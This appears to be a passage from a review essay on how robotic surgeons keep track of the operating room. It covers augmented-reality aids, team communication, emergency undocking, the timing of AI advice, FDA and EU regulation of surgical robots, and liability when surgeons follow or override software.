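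The review *Augmented Reality (AR) for Surgical Robotic and Autonomous Systems* suggests dividing such information into layers that can be chosen by importance. Vital signs, for example, might appear as a thin strip at the edge of the picture that stays grey until the blood pressure falls by an amount the surgeon and anaesthetist agreed on beforehand. The strip would clutter the picture less than four constantly changing numbers, but the surgeon might still overlook it.

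### Helping the assistant see and the team speak

The bedside assistant works beside the patient but has to look at a monitor elsewhere to see what the instruments are doing. Long Qian and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built ARssist, an augmented-reality system for robotic surgery. Its headset shows the assistant the hidden instruments where they would appear if the patient's skin were transparent.

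In another bench test, seven people, from a medical student to senior surgeons, did an assistant's tasks in a mock abdomen with a robot docked over it. They found it easy to touch a straw with any of the displays. In harder tasks, such as stapling and pulling a ring along a path, they were faster and made fewer errors with a 3D headset. They took an average of 23 seconds to move the ring with a low-resolution headset and 14 seconds with a sharper one.

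*First use of augmented reality headset in minimally invasive general surgery* (Broderick, Spurzem and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of keyhole operations, begun in August 2024, in which surgeons and trainees wore Apple's Vision Pro so that they didn't have to look away to a monitor. This shows that people can operate in a headset, but assistants in robotic surgery also have to watch for and avoid the robot's moving arms, which a headset could hide if it narrowed their side vision.

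Teams can change how they speak without new equipment. In some robotic operations, Randell and colleagues saw habits that they recommend to all teams, such as getting the assistant's attention before making a request and answering requests aloud. They also recommend that staff watch both the screen and the robot's arms.

Answering every request aloud could lead to too much talk in the operating room. Catchpole and colleagues point out that staff need to reply aloud mainly when the surgeon can't see the response on the screen, such as when a nurse loads a clip. Wong and Crowe suggest that communication with the bedside team may matter most during instrument changes, so teams could start by answering aloud then.

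For the routine to work, the surgeon also has to notice when no reply comes and ask for one. *RAS-NOTECHS*, a paper on the Oxford rating tool, surveyed the teamwork behaviours that researchers had recommended and found only one publication that mentioned this step. There is also little evidence on how to teach such habits. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* found little research on training beyond one study, in which a new emergency procedure and simulation training raised teamwork scores over six months.

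Checklists can prompt people to share information that nobody has asked for. *The second “time-out”* (Song, Vemana and colleagues, 2013) proposes stopping three to four hours into a long robotic operation. The team turns on the lights, leaves the robot docked and looks under the drapes to see whether the patient has slipped or is pressing on a nerve. The anaesthetist reviews trends in blood loss and vital signs, looking for slow deterioration, and the nurses recount the instruments and swabs. The surgeon considers whether the operation is making progress, and whether to convert or ask a colleague for advice.

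That last item suits surgeons who lose track of time at the console. Song's hospital made the checklist voluntary when it was introduced. Some surgeons liked it, and it could take as little as a few minutes, but the paper reports no results on its effect. A check at three hours also doesn't help with a collision in the first hour.

The medicolegal review also recommends a robot-specific briefing before every operation, covering the plan for emergency conversion and what to do if an instrument fails. But the expert panels in *Standardising robotic system setup* and *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* did not agree that teams should assign emergency roles at every briefing, perhaps because such emergencies are rare. People may stop listening to a briefing that always covers the same unlikely events.

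### Showing what the machine is doing

*Towards Safer Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2023) tested an augmented-reality aid for avoiding collisions inside the camera's view. Ten people did the same task with the ordinary picture and with the aid:

| Average result | Ordinary picture | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 23.8 | 13.7 |
| Closest distance | 0.5 mm | 1.9 mm |
| Time taken | 175 seconds | 167 seconds (not a significant difference) |

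The aid prevented about 42% of the collisions without slowing people down. It can't warn about arms that collide outside the patient, because the camera doesn't show them.

Careful setup can prevent some of those collisions. Some newer robots mount each arm on its own cart, which in theory lets a team arrange the arms so that they never collide. *The use of laser-assisted cart positioning significantly reduces the docking time* reports that lasers help staff position these carts faster. It also notes that arms still collide, especially on earlier da Vinci models, and that in the worst case the surgeon has to make a new port.

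Surgeons also need to know which mode the robot is in. A surgeon who controls three instruments with two hands has to switch one hand between two of them, and the same hand movement then moves a different instrument. In aviation, confusion about modes may have contributed to a crash in 1992, when an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

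Similarly, a console could label each instrument with the hand that controls it and the scaling ratio. Error messages could show which arm has stopped, whether the others still work and what to do next. These ideas seem sensible, but researchers would need to test whether surgeons understand the new displays and messages better than the current ones.

The surgical team needs a plan for removing the robot quickly if there is a fault or a bleed. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 experts from ten countries to agree on one. Thirty-five had experienced at least one emergency undocking, but only 28 worked in units with a formal protocol. The panel agreed on 37 statements. The surgeon should announce the emergency and say which arms to remove. The team should reply, stop all non-essential work and repeat aloud which arm must stay in place because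 it is controlling the bleeding. The researchers then put the steps in order themselves, without a panel vote.

One agreed rule is that the bedside team should not start removing instruments until the console surgeon tells them to. This stops anyone from pulling out the instrument that is holding a torn vessel shut. But it works only if the surgeon knows there is an emergency, and the urologist was the last person in the room to find out. The protocol therefore also needs a rule for how the anaesthetist raises the alarm. Only two of the 52 panellists were anaesthetists.

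Teams also have to know the machine. *Standardising robotic system setup* warns that the patient cart can't be driven away while any arm is attached to a port. If the power fails, staff need to find the manual drive lever, and they may need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws by hand.

Simulations suggest that rehearsal helps teams respond faster to emergencies. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams took an average of 58.2 seconds to start chest compressions in the first round and 31.8 seconds in the third. They undocked a da Vinci in about half the time they needed for another robot, but compressions did not start significantly sooner. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated emergency conversions, during which conversion time fell by 55.2%. Many errors were steps done in the wrong order, or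 people and equipment getting in each other's way, so the team reorganised the room.

These teams knew an emergency was coming, so the results reflect how fast people act more than how fast they recognise a problem. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance*, 88.5% of respondents wanted teams to rehearse emergency undocking regularly.

### Asking the surgeon first

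Explanations have not reliably helped doctors catch wrong advice from software, so another approach is to change when the advice appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some designs made people decide before they saw the computer's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared right away, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

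Committing to an answer first can make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A surgeon who has told the whole team that a tube is the cystic duct may find it even harder to back down.

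In surgery, the software could show nothing until the surgeon had pointed to the duct and named it, and then give a warning only if its own identification was different. The more often the software was wrong, the less seriously surgeons would take these warnings. Suppose that in 1,000 operations the surgeon misidentifies the duct in 5 and the software in 50, mostly in different operations. The software would give about 55 warnings, and the surgeon would be right in about 50 of those cases, so surgeons would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

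Letting the software abstain when its confidence is low could make its warnings more believable. Suppose it gives no answer in the 150 hardest operations and is wrong in only 10 of the other 850. If all five of the surgeon's mistakes are among the 850, the software and the surgeon disagree 15 times, and the surgeon is wrong in a third of those cases. But if four of the five mistakes are among the 150 hardest operations, the software can catch only one. Abstaining helps most if the software and the surgeon tend to make mistakes in different operations.

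In radiology, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that decides for each scan whether to rely on an AI's reading or leave the scan to a clinician. On stored British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. Surgical software that did the same would have to show clearly when it was giving no judgement, because a surgeon might assume an uncoloured area is safe.

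### An arm near the patient's head

Staff told Randell's group about a near miss in which a nurse stopped the robot's arms from hitting a patient's head. Several of these designs could work together in such a case, where someone or something has to notice the arm, the surgeon has to find out, and the arm has to stop in time.

The team could start by placing the console so that the surgeon can see the patient's head by looking up. Since the surgeon will rarely look up, the team also chooses someone to watch the head. The circulating nurse or the anaesthetist may be a better choice than the assistant, who has to look at the screen during instrument changes. Anyone can call "Stop, head". The surgeon stops moving, says "stopped", and waits until the person watching says the arm is clear.

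The robot could provide a second safeguard. Sensors in the joints already measure where its arms are, but it has no information about where the patient's head is. Staff would have to mark the position with a tracked pointer, or a depth camera above the table could find it. The robot should then warn the surgeon at a distance of

warning distance = arm speed × (time to notice + time to react + time to stop) + error in the measured position

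Suppose the outer part of the arm moves at 100 millimetres a second, the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds in all, and the measurement may be off by 30 millimetres. The warning then has to come at 180 millimetres. An automatic stop that takes a tenth of a second would need only 40. This suggests two zones:

| Distance from the head | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 180 mm | Nothing | One person watches the head |
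| 40 to 180 mm | Shows a small arrow at the edge of the surgeon's view and a light on the arm | The surgeon slows down, and the person watching checks the gap |
| Less than 40 mm | Sounds an alarm and holds the arm, allowing it to move only away from the head | The surgeon stops, and the assistant repositions the arm |

Warnings from the outer zone should be silent because most would be unnecessary. If an arm came dangerously close in one operation in 200, but passed safely through the outer zone twice in every operation, there would be 400 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. Unnecessary alarms are already common in intensive care units, where Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in 31 days and found that about 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false.

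The warning might also make people less watchful. Suppose the person watching would miss 20% of dangerous approaches and the robot 10%, and that their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss only 2%. If the person relaxed and began to miss 50%, together they would miss 5%, which is still far less than the 20% missed without a warning. The greater danger is that the robot's information becomes wrong. If someone tilts the table and forgets to mark the head again, the robot may miss nearly every approach when the team has stopped looking. The system should therefore switch off whenever the table moves and visibly alert the team.

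Researchers could test all this by steering a robot arm towards a mannequin's head during a simulated operation. They could measure how close the arm came with the current arrangement, with the new routine alone, with the warning alone and with both. If the routine alone worked nearly as well as the two together, a hospital could adopt it without waiting for a new robot, although the person watching the head would have less attention for other work.

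### Recording the operating room

Near misses like this one usually go unrecorded. Operating-room recorders could change that by storing the camera's picture, video of the room, speech and the patient's vital signs together. The best known is the OR Black Box, developed by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov in Toronto. James Jung and colleagues (2020) used it in 132 keyhole operations and counted a median of 138 distracting sounds and 20 errors per operation. Most surgical errors are small and do no harm, so incident reports rarely mention them.

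In the urologist's case, a recorder could have shown when the blood pressure fell, who noticed and how long it took anyone to tell the surgeon. Researchers can also analyse teamwork automatically. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study that used sensors to measure non-technical skills from people's speech and their distance from one another.

Staff may reasonably see recording as surveillance. A nurse who thinks a recording could be used in a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit may say less, and surgeons at a console depend on people speaking freely. Blurring faces and altering voices helps only a little, because colleagues will know who was working in the room that day. Strict rules against using recordings for discipline would reassure staff more, but an injured patient may have a good claim to see the recording.

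Hospitals could check whether recorders discourage staff from speaking up. Observers could count how often staff speak to the surgeon unprompted in the months before and after a hospital installs a recorder. If the number fell, the recorder would be making robotic surgery more dangerous in at least one way, however much the hospital learned from the recordings.

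## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Manufacturers could build many of these safeguards into their robots, and hospitals could adopt the rest, but few rules require them to. Regulators mainly check whether a robot is safe and effective enough to sell. They assess the surgeon's situation awareness only indirectly, and largely leave it to manufacturers and hospitals to ensure that surgeons are competent.

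### How a robot reaches the American market

Most surgical robots reach American hospitals through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its robot is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new robot is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

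As Agler explains, a moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route and then serves as a predicate for others. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly.

Comparing a new robot with a predicate can show that the new robot's instruments are less steady, but it shows much less about a weakness that all robots share. A new console that hides the operating room from the surgeon is equivalent if every console on the market hides it just as much.

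The FDA can ask for more under the De Novo route. Innolitics' *DEN230025*, a summary of the FDA's record on Virtual Incision's miniature robot for bowel surgery, lists clinical testing and a mandatory training programme for users and hospitals. But the clinical studies can be small. Innolitics' *DEN230084* describes a study of 50 patients, with no comparison group, for a robot made by the Swiss company Distalmotion. If none of 50 patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Distalmotion's console lets the surgeon stay sterile, which should save time in an emergency conversion, but the study might well not include one.

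Follow-up is often short too. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, clearances for operations often done on cancer patients, such as prostate removal, are based on 30 days of follow-up. Longer studies sometimes come later. Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)* describes a submission to drop the label's precaution about prostate removal, which relied on a database study of 24,350 patients in which survival was no worse with the robot. That finding is useful to patients, but survival rates don't measure whether surgeons knew what was happening outside the viewer.

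Some people question whether the FDA should study such outcomes. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, the lawyers Shapiro and Mullen (2021) complained that the agency had stopped clearing new robots as general tools and was regulating them almost like treatments. Their complaint is somewhat persuasive if a robot only carries out the surgeon's movements, but less so if it also changes what the surgeon perceives.

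The FDA considers the user most directly through human factors testing, in which surgeons and staff try out the controls, displays and instructions. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced final guidance on what human factors evidence manufacturers should submit, depending on the risk. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the final version adds risk factors and examples to a 2022 draft.

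Earlier FDA guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users, such as surgeons or nurses. A test with 15 surgeons has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one surgeon in ten would make, but only a 14% chance of revealing a mistake that one in 100 would make. The tests also concentrate on tasks the manufacturer identified in advance. They can show that surgeons know how to switch between instruments, but a short simulation is unlikely to show whether they would forget a grasper outside the camera's view in the fourth hour of an operation.

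The FDA expects manufacturers to provide adequate training, but it doesn't supervise or accredit that training, and it generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot.

### Fifty pages on teleoperated robots

The FDA held a workshop on surgical robots in 2015. SurgRob's *FDA discussion paper on Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) lists the agency's questions, including what role training and simulation should have in reviewing a robot before sale. The FDA issued draft guidance 11 years later, on 24 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). A blog post from the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), says this appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre. Like all FDA guidance, it makes non-binding recommendations.

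Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists the main topics of the 50-page draft. Several correspond to problems that surgeons have at the console:

| Topic in the draft | Why it matters to the surgeon |
|---|---|
| Stability and latency | A delayed picture or movement makes the surgeon overshoot, and delayed force feedback can make the controls shake |
| Motion and position control | The instrument has to go where the surgeon directs it and hold still when the surgeon uses the clutch |
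| Visualisation | The surgeon relies on the picture for nearly everything, including force |
| Labelling | Users need to know what the robot can't do |
| Training | Surgeons and staff have to learn the particular model |

Regulators can check latency, for example. If an instrument moves at 50 millimetres a second and the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, the instrument will have travelled another 10 millimetres by the time the surgeon sees it reach a blood vessel. An engineer can measure that delay on a bench. It is much harder to measure whether a surgeon knows that the patient's blood pressure is falling, because that depends on the anaesthetist, the loudspeakers and the team's habits as well as the robot.

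The draft also covers software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation and clinical data. *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026) describes it as covering robots of all types, but Medmarc, in a more detailed account, reports that it excludes robotic catheters. The draft applies to teleoperated systems under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and remote operation, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. TSolution One mills bone by itself, so it seems to fall outside the draft.

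The FDA counts teleoperation as local if the console is in the same operating room as the patient, and as remote if it is anywhere else, even the next room. This distinction is sensible because a surgeon in the same room can at least look up or walk to the table.

*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that industry and patient groups want changes to the FDA's draft guidance on these devices. They want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The last request matters most for the surgeon's awareness, because simulation is the only safe way to find out how a surgeon copes when the robot fails. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026)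 reports that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Autonomous and remote robots

The FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Medmarc lists the planned questions: what terms to use, which technical issues matter most, what the likely benefits and risks are, and how policy should treat robots still in development. The event page, the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), presents the workshop as an exchange of views to help the agency weigh benefits and risks, and not as a step that would itself set rules. (FDA documents from late 2026 may refer to "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "AI".)

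RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and that developments in several fields have sped up work on autonomy. Agler had said in August that autonomous devices might work more consistently, tire their users less and bring specialist care to remote places. But Agler also warned that a device might complete a mistaken action before anyone could stop it, or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy, and that clinicians might show automation bias or reject good advice. To reduce these risks, Agler suggests human factors testing, animal and clinical studies, and validation of the algorithm.

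Agler also warned manufacturers that adding autonomy can change a device's risk class, so a robot that once needed only a 510(k) might need premarket approval. The FDA could then demand direct evidence about how surgeons supervise the robot, since it would learn little about this from a comparison with a teleoperated predicate.

Other parts of government are already funding such robots. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on projects that include robots for treating strokes from inside the blood vessels.

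The FDA is also reconsidering how to test generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper of 18 August on the technology's risks, evaluation and monitoring. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, one option is to assess such software partly by testing its competence, as hospitals and examiners do with clinicians. The discussion paper cites two studies that call generative AI too "opaque" for the present system. A competence test could show how often an overlay is right, but it would show what happens when a surgeon relies on the overlay only if surgeons took part in the test.

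Software can also change after it passes review. The FDA lets manufacturers agree on certain updates with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, and then make them without a new submission. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026), an agenda for a meeting with regulators, includes these plans and the explainability of AI. Updates can improve software, but a surgeon who has taken 200 operations to learn where an overlay tends to fail may have to learn again.

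### What European law adds

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check the evidence for a surgical robot before it can get a CE mark, as it does for all but the lowest-risk devices. Software that informs treatment decisions falls into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or serious harm, and into the highest if it could cause death or irreversible damage.

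The regulation also ranks the ways to reduce risk. A manufacturer should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. Telling the surgeon to watch for errors belongs to the last category, so a manufacturer shouldn't be able to rely on it if it could have made the robot stop by itself. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says that the safety standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, in effect requires them to use sensor feedback to control their movements.

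The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body has to check. The Act does not cover a teleoperated robot without AI. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and sets out what those people must be able to do. Unusually for a law, it mentions automation bias by name.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Why this can be difficult in surgery |
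|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | An overlay may show a near-guess and a firm result in the same colour |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Knowing about the bias doesn't reveal which suggestion is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A heatmap can highlight the right duct under the wrong label |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Nobody can reverse a cut |
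| Stop the system safely | A robot may finish cutting before the surgeon reacts |

A manufacturer could arguably meet the second requirement with a paragraph in the manual and a slide in the training course, and surgeons might still accept as many wrong suggestions as before. The article would protect patients better if notified bodies interpreted "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors.

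The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't require the overseer to be the surgeon. A hospital could assign a second surgeon or the bedside assistant to watch a robot's autonomous steps, but an assistant who is afraid to contradict the surgeon lacks authority in practice, even if the hospital has formally granted it.

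Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. On either timetable, hospitals were using surgical AI in 2026 without the protection of Article 14.

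### What surgeons' organisations want

Surgeons' organisations broadly agree that the surgeon should remain in charge, and increasingly want rules to support this. SAGES, the American society that also warned against accepting AI advice uncritically, argues in a white paper on regulation that device classes work well for tools with fixed functions but poorly for instruments that combine hardware and AI.

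In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, published in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, the trauma surgeon Jacobs (2026) calls for standards like those that made flying safer, covering training, certification and accountability. This is Jacobs's personal view, not the College's policy. Jacobs also argues that patients should know "who—or what" is operating on them and who will answer for a bad result. Jacobs notes that the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, improved surgery in the last century by setting standards, and calls for a similar effort now.

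Jacobs also states that robotic surgery has reached level 4 on the autonomy scale, but Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot at that level up to December 2023. A professional body writing rules for "level 4 robots" would first have to specify whose scale it was using.

RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that the American Medical Association welcomed draft FDA guidance on AI devices because better labelling would tell doctors how manufacturers had validated the devices. Another group objected that the draft encouraged monitoring after sale but didn't require it. This gap is serious for surgical software because the rarest errors will probably appear only after thousands of operations.

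In Britain, NICE advises the National Health Service on treatments. Its draft guidance recommended five soft-tissue robots, including the da Vinci Xi and Medtronic's Hugo, on the condition that researchers gather more evidence while the robots are in use. The guidance did not cover prostate removal, where robotic surgery is already established practice.

### Is a responsible surgeon a sufficient safeguard?

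Most of these rules assume that a qualified person will notice when something goes wrong. The FDA's draft covers robots under a practitioner's control or supervision, Article 14 depends on a human overseer, and surgeons' organisations want the surgeon to make the final decision. Relying on the surgeon is reasonable, because a surgeon can recognise problems that the designers never imagined and has strong professional and personal reasons to refuse a dangerous suggestion. Patients have also done well on average under this arrangement with teleoperated robots.

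But a surgeon can be responsible for an error without being able to prevent it. To prevent it, the surgeon needs the relevant information, an understanding of it, and time to act. The urologist whose patient died at the table was fully responsible for the operation but didn't know that the patient was in trouble. The console's screen didn't show the patient's blood pressure, and a stricter duty of care would not have changed that.

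The assumption can also distort a manufacturer's estimate of risk. Suppose an overlay is wrong in one of every 1,000 suggestions, and the manufacturer assumes surgeons will reject nine in ten of the wrong ones. The manufacturer would then expect surgeons to accept one wrong suggestion for every 10,000 the overlay makes. If surgeons accepted about 60% of the wrong ones, as in the incision experiment, the figure would be about six in 10,000.

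Regulators could ask manufacturers to measure how often surgeons reject wrong suggestions instead of assuming a rate. In a human factors test, 15 surgeons could each judge four wrong overlays hidden among many correct ones. If surgeons reject 90% of wrong suggestions, they should reject about 54 of the 60. At the rate in the incision experiment, they would reject only about 24. Even a test this small could distinguish the two rates, though surgeons who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

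Since a surgeon can usually correct a badly aimed camera but can't undo a wrong cut, regulators should be stricter about fast or irreversible errors. They should require either an automatic safeguard against such errors or evidence that surgeons can intervene in time. This would make approval slower and more expensive, and could delay robots that would help patients. These drawbacks seem justified for a robot that cuts by itself, but probably not for one that only moves the camera.

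### Who is liable when the surgeon follows or overrides the machine?

Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for harm. In the United States, a patient who sues a surgeon for malpractice generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The software's advice doesn't replace that standard. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the consequences in 2019:

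| If the patient is harmed | The surgeon followed the software | The surgeon overrode the software |
|---|---|---|
| The software advised standard care | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| The software advised something else | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

In gallbladder surgery, standard care includes properly identifying the duct before cutting it. If a surgeon without a clear view cuts the wrong duct because an overlay marked it as safe, reliance on the software is a poor defence. The safest course legally is to follow standard practice and use the software to confirm it. This protects patients from bad advice, but it also discourages surgeons from following good advice that departs from standard practice.

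Jurors may not apply the rules so strictly. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 50% sided with the patient when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it. A surgeon who ignores a correct warning could face the same reaction, especially if a video recorded both the warning and the cut. Fear of this could push surgeons to defer to software they should be checking.

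Manufacturers and hospitals can be liable too. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient had suffered serious complications from a da Vinci prostate removal, the surgeon's first without supervision by an experienced colleague. The Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's risks, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it.

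Remote surgery raises further questions about licensing and jurisdiction. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. An American surgeon would need a licence in each state where patients were treated, and a patient injured by a surgeon in another country might first have to establish which country's law applied.

Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent harm. The association wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for failures of the system itself. US law could produce the opposite result. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against manufacturers over the safety of devices with premarket approval, though not claims over devices cleared through the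 510(k) route. If a robot's autonomy means it needs premarket approval, an injured patient may find it harder to sue the manufacturer, and so have more reason to sue the supervising surgeon.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. If a defective robot injures a patient and the surgeon fails to stop it, the surgeon's failure doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.
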